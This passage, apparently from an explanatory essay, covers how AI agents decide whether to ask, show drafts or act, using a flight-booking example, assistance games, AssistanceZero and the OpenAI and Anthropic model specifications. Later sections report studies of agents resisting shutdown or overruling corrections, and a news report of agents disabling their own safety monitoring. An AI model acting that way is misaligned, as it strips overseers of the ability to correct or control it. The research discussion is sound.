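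This rule counts only the benefit to today's booking. If Ana's answer still holds on her next trip, it is worth about 6 points there too, and 12 points over two trips is more than the 10 points lost by asking. Later trips also matter because, once the agent does all the booking, Ana no longer chooses flights herself, so the agent learns about her taste only when she answers a question, corrects it or complains. To take this into account, the agent has to plan its questions and bookings together.

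### A game in which only one player knows the goal

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine pursue the person's goal and only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. The game has two players, a human and a robot, and goes like this:

1. The human learns θ, the parameters of her reward function. The robot doesn't see θ, but both players know how likely each value was beforehand.
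2. Both players see the current state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the human's parameters θ.
4. Each sees what the other did, the state changes and they choose again.

The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually discounted. In Ana's case, θ would include how much she minds a stop. Her actions would include answering a message or editing an itinerary, and the agent's would include searching, asking and buying. Asking a question takes some of Ana's time and changes what the agent believes. The agent weighs these effects as it would those of any other action, so it needs no separate rule for when to ask.

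Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

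They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A demonstrator who was teaching also visited other good spots, and the robot then did significantly better on its own. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, and Ana doesn't know how her agent learns. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what an action reveals depends on the person's entire strategy, including what she would have done with a different goal. A robot that expects teaching infers a clear preference for staples from two staples, which would be wrong if the person values the two almost equally and isn't trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program real people to follow the human's part of the best strategy.

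### Learning while working

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance games with systems that learn a reward function first and then act on it. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. Every pie needs dough, so it makes the dough and waits to hear about the filling. In another example, the robot asks how to dispose of worm-eaten apples only if it finds some, whereas a system that finished learning before it started work would have to ask every time.

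Ana's agent can avoid unnecessary questions in the same way. It needs to know whether she wants to pay for a checked bag only if the best fare excludes one. If that happens on one trip in five and each question carries a 10-point penalty, asking beforehand loses 10 points per trip, while waiting until the issue arises loses 2 on average. People may also find later questions easier to answer. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that people usually have to supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they are least certain what information would help. But if the agent waits, Ana may be asleep when it needs her answer.

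Meanwhile, the agent can do the work needed whatever she answers, such as checking connections and ruling out fares that would get her there after her dinner.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a planner can treat one as a partially observable Markov decision process, the model Boutilier used for elicitation, but the planner then has to specify what the person would do under every possible preference. With three actions and 20 possible preferences, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, plans for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows her own preferences. Researchers still solved only small games, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

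*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In the game, a Minecraft player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant can both place and break blocks, and they gain a point for every correct change and lose one for every wrong change. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

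AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search program then uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. The assistant can start with work that requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the player has outlined it, and leave the decorations until later.

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant to imitate a human expert, much as developers fine-tune language models on examples written by people. They tested both assistants with a simulated builder and then with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with a human expert, in varying order.

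| Assistant | Actions by the simulated builder | Share of the house the assistant built | People's rating of its helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

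The experiment shows that an agent can be useful while it is still very unsure of the goal. However, the participants had a blueprint, so they never had to work out what they wanted, and the assistant couldn't ask questions in words, so it could learn only from what they built and broke. A misplaced block is also much easier to fix than a wrong plane ticket, since removing the block takes one action.

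### Applying the idea to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a developer could train a language model in the same way. The person's and the assistant's messages become the moves, and the hidden goal is a written task description or a set of tests that a program must pass. One language model plays the person, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. Training would then reward early questions that help several messages later. It would reward merely appearing helpful less, because the judge is given the real goal. CollabLLM and the clarifier that Deng, Li and colleagues trained already use parts of this method, and they also depend on realistic simulated users.

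*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method that trains a model to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes she wants, without inferring a reward. This includes handing back control when an important decision comes up. With a simulated programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% over a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Such an agent might narrow 60 flights to two and let Ana choose between them. That protects her from a wrong guess, but it also leaves her with part of the job she wanted to hand over.

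### Drafts, options and reversible steps

A question in words is only one way to check a guess. The agent could also prepare a complete booking and show it to Ana before paying. Suppose glancing at this draft costs her 4 points instead of 10, but she notices only 61% of wrong ones. (In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered no questions accepted 39% of faulty recommendations unchanged.) This table shows how much better each choice is than booking without any contact:

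| What the agent knows | Expected loss from guessing | Show a draft | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 70/30 prior | 18 | +7.0 | +8.0 |
| Two direct bookings | 14.4 | +4.8 | +4.4 |
| Three direct bookings | 6 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| Three direct bookings, and a wrong flight is worth −100 | 20 | +8.2 | +10.0 |

With these numbers, the agent should book without checking when the expected loss is below about 6.6 points, show a draft when it is between 6.6 and 15.4, and ask when it is higher. A draft works best in the middle range because it takes Ana little effort to review, but she will miss some mistakes. The boundaries depend on invented point values and on a catch rate from a different task. The calculation also assumes that Ana never changes a correct draft and that correcting a wrong one takes no extra effort.

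A draft also lets the user check many small details at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant replies with a short list that includes non-stop flights as an assumption, three nights near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000, and invites corrections. Suppose a list covers six details, each with a 5% chance of a mistake that would lose the user 60 points. The expected loss is 3 points per detail, so it isn't worth asking about any of them separately if each question loses her 10 points. But if reading the whole list also loses her 10 points and she catches 61% of the mistakes, the list prevents about 11 points of expected loss.

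An agent can't always tell from a rejection what to change in its draft. If there are only two flights, rejecting one identifies the other, but a complicated plan can be wrong in many ways, and participants in Tang and colleagues' study often left out the fact that would have corrected it. An agent can reduce this problem by making the parts of its draft easy to edit separately. Claude Code's users rejected plans more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people read plans more critically.

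When the agent has several plausible guesses, it can learn more by showing a few contrasting options than by showing a single draft. Suppose it shows Ana a €120 flight with a stop, a €200 direct flight at ten and a €150 direct flight at six in the morning. If she picks the last one, the agent learns that she would rather get up early than change planes or pay €50 more. Options also help people who can't describe what they want, like the sweater shoppers who could usually state a preference after seeing examples. But Ana has to compare the flights, and she can choose only from what the agent shows her. If she would rather leave the next day, the agent learns little about that from her choice.

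Stating an assumption causes even less delay, because the agent can keep working. It might write "I'm looking for the cheapest fare, even if it has a stop" and continue its search. If Ana objects, the agent learns her preference from one message. If she says nothing, it learns less. Suppose she would object 61% of the time if the assumption were wrong and never if it were right. Her silence then raises the probability that she prefers the cheap flight from 70% to 86%. If she reads only half of the agent's messages, her silence raises it to just 77%.

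The agent can also take a step it can undo. Suppose holding the direct fare until the evening lowers the outcome for Ana by 2 points, and a question after her meeting lowers it by 3 instead of 10. After three direct bookings, her answer is worth about 6 points, so holding the fare and asking later leaves her about 1 point better off than booking straight away. The agent learns nothing about her preference from the hold, but it gains time to ask at a better moment. OpenAI's specification similarly favours steps that the assistant can reverse by itself over ones that the user would have to undo. In one of its examples, an assistant offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. Some steps only look reversible. For example, Muse couldn't have taken back Matt Robb's address even if it had cancelled the sale of his keyboard.

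### When an agent stops deferring

An agent's choice to act, ask or show a draft depends on its model of the person, and standard models can be poor. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of how people build a house. After five minutes, the two that assumed people act almost optimally had finished 96% and 97% of the house, while real people had finished 42%. A model that combined planning with imitation of real players reached 44% and also produced better assistants.

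Inference can also fail if the machine assumes people already know what they want, as Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). They model a robot helping someone who is still learning which options she likes. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the assistant estimates a person's biases as well as her goals during the task. These extensions make the model more realistic, but the agent must infer more from the same few choices.

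An agent with a wrong model may also ignore corrections. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and let her decide. If U is the action's value to her compared with doing nothing, and she always judges correctly, letting her decide is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as much as acting or switching off is worth, and more if the robot is unsure whether U is positive.

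Suppose Ana's agent thinks there is an 80% chance that buying a ticket now would leave her 40 points better off than buying nothing, and a 20% chance that it would leave her 100 points worse off. Buying immediately is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 points on average. Letting her stop a bad purchase raises the average to 0.8 × 40 = 32 points, so the agent should let her decide.

But people make mistakes. If Ana misjudged more than 38% of purchases, stopping good ones or allowing bad ones, the agent would do better not to give her the choice. That threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident that the purchase is good. If it thinks the chance of a bad purchase is only 1%, it should defer to her only if she is wrong less than about 2.5% of the time. An overconfident agent would therefore overrule someone who is right 95% of the time, just when she is trying to correct it.

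Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in the reward functions an agent considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the true reward function isn't among them, more evidence may make the agent more confident in a wrong one. Andrew Garber and colleagues found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person may avoid shutdown when the two have different information.

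One reply is to keep the agent uncertain by making it consider a wide range of goals and allow for errors in its own model. This helps, but nobody can list every goal a person might have, and an agent that never became confident would ask too many questions. Carey recommended looking for systems that rely on fewer assumptions to obey a shutdown command, such as the assumption that one small, verified component works correctly. For Ana, the equivalent might be a spending limit that her bank enforces. It would work even if the agent were certain that she wanted to spend more.

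### Knowing a wish and having permission

A spending limit also concerns permission, which the calculations so far haven't distinguished from preference. Evidence about Ana's taste can make the agent nearly certain that she wants the direct flight, but only Ana, or someone she has put in charge, can authorise the agent to spend her money. Permission doesn't show what she wants either, since she may prefer the €120 fare even if her employer allows up to €500.

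The agent may compare only the actions the user has permitted. Suppose it is 99% sure that Ana prefers the €200 direct flight, but she has authorised it to spend only €150. The cheap flight is worth about 41 points and the direct one about 99. Although the agent has almost nothing left to learn about her taste, asking her to raise the limit could gain her about 58 points, before any deduction for bothering her with the question. If it can't reach her, it should choose among the actions she has allowed, which include waiting.

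OpenAI uses the term "scope of autonomy" for what the user and the assistant have agreed. The scope specifies which subtasks the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or access and when it must pause. It also needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. Any other agents the assistant brings in must keep to the same terms. The assistant may not go beyond the scope even if that seems best for the user. Robb's "always allow" was too broad by this standard.

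An agent can also read too much into an ordinary instruction. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### What developers want their models to ask

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to interpret requests. Claude should interpret what the user wants right now "neither too literally nor too liberally", and consider the goal behind the request and any standards the user might not think to mention, such as keeping a program in its existing language. It should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

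Ana's request is ambiguous because two plausible flights would satisfy it. But whether Claude should ask her which one she wants also depends on how much a mistake would hurt her. The sentence on ambiguity doesn't mention stakes, so Claude has to weigh them itself. This fits Anthropic's approach, which favours judgment over detailed rules. Askell and colleagues also warn that excessive caution does harm, so asking about everything isn't a safe default.

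OpenAI gives more detailed instructions. If the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask questions when appropriate. When it takes actions, it should try to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should lean towards asking before a step with serious consequences if an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, may contain a mistake or comes from an unclear source. OpenAI also wants the agreed scope to settle the most consequential uncertainties without needless interruptions, and warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can teach them to approve everything. This is close to the value-of-information approach, but it doesn't involve calculating numerical values.

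OpenAI's assistant assumes by default that a user's preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person. This avoids many trivial questions but can serve people with unusual tastes badly, as in Park, Donahue and Raghavan's model. The London example shows a partial remedy, since a user who doesn't mind a stop can correct the non-stop assumption before the assistant buys anything.

These details come from the October 2025 version of the specification. OpenAI updated it in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention the rules on scope or clarification. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

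Both companies are describing the behaviour they want, and acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way. Their rules differ most on limits. OpenAI requires an assistant to stay within the scope the user approved, whereas Anthropic's firmest demand is that Claude not undermine human oversight of AI. Both rules are meant to hold however confident the model is in its reasoning, so neither depends on the kind of estimate that makes an overconfident agent ignore a correction.
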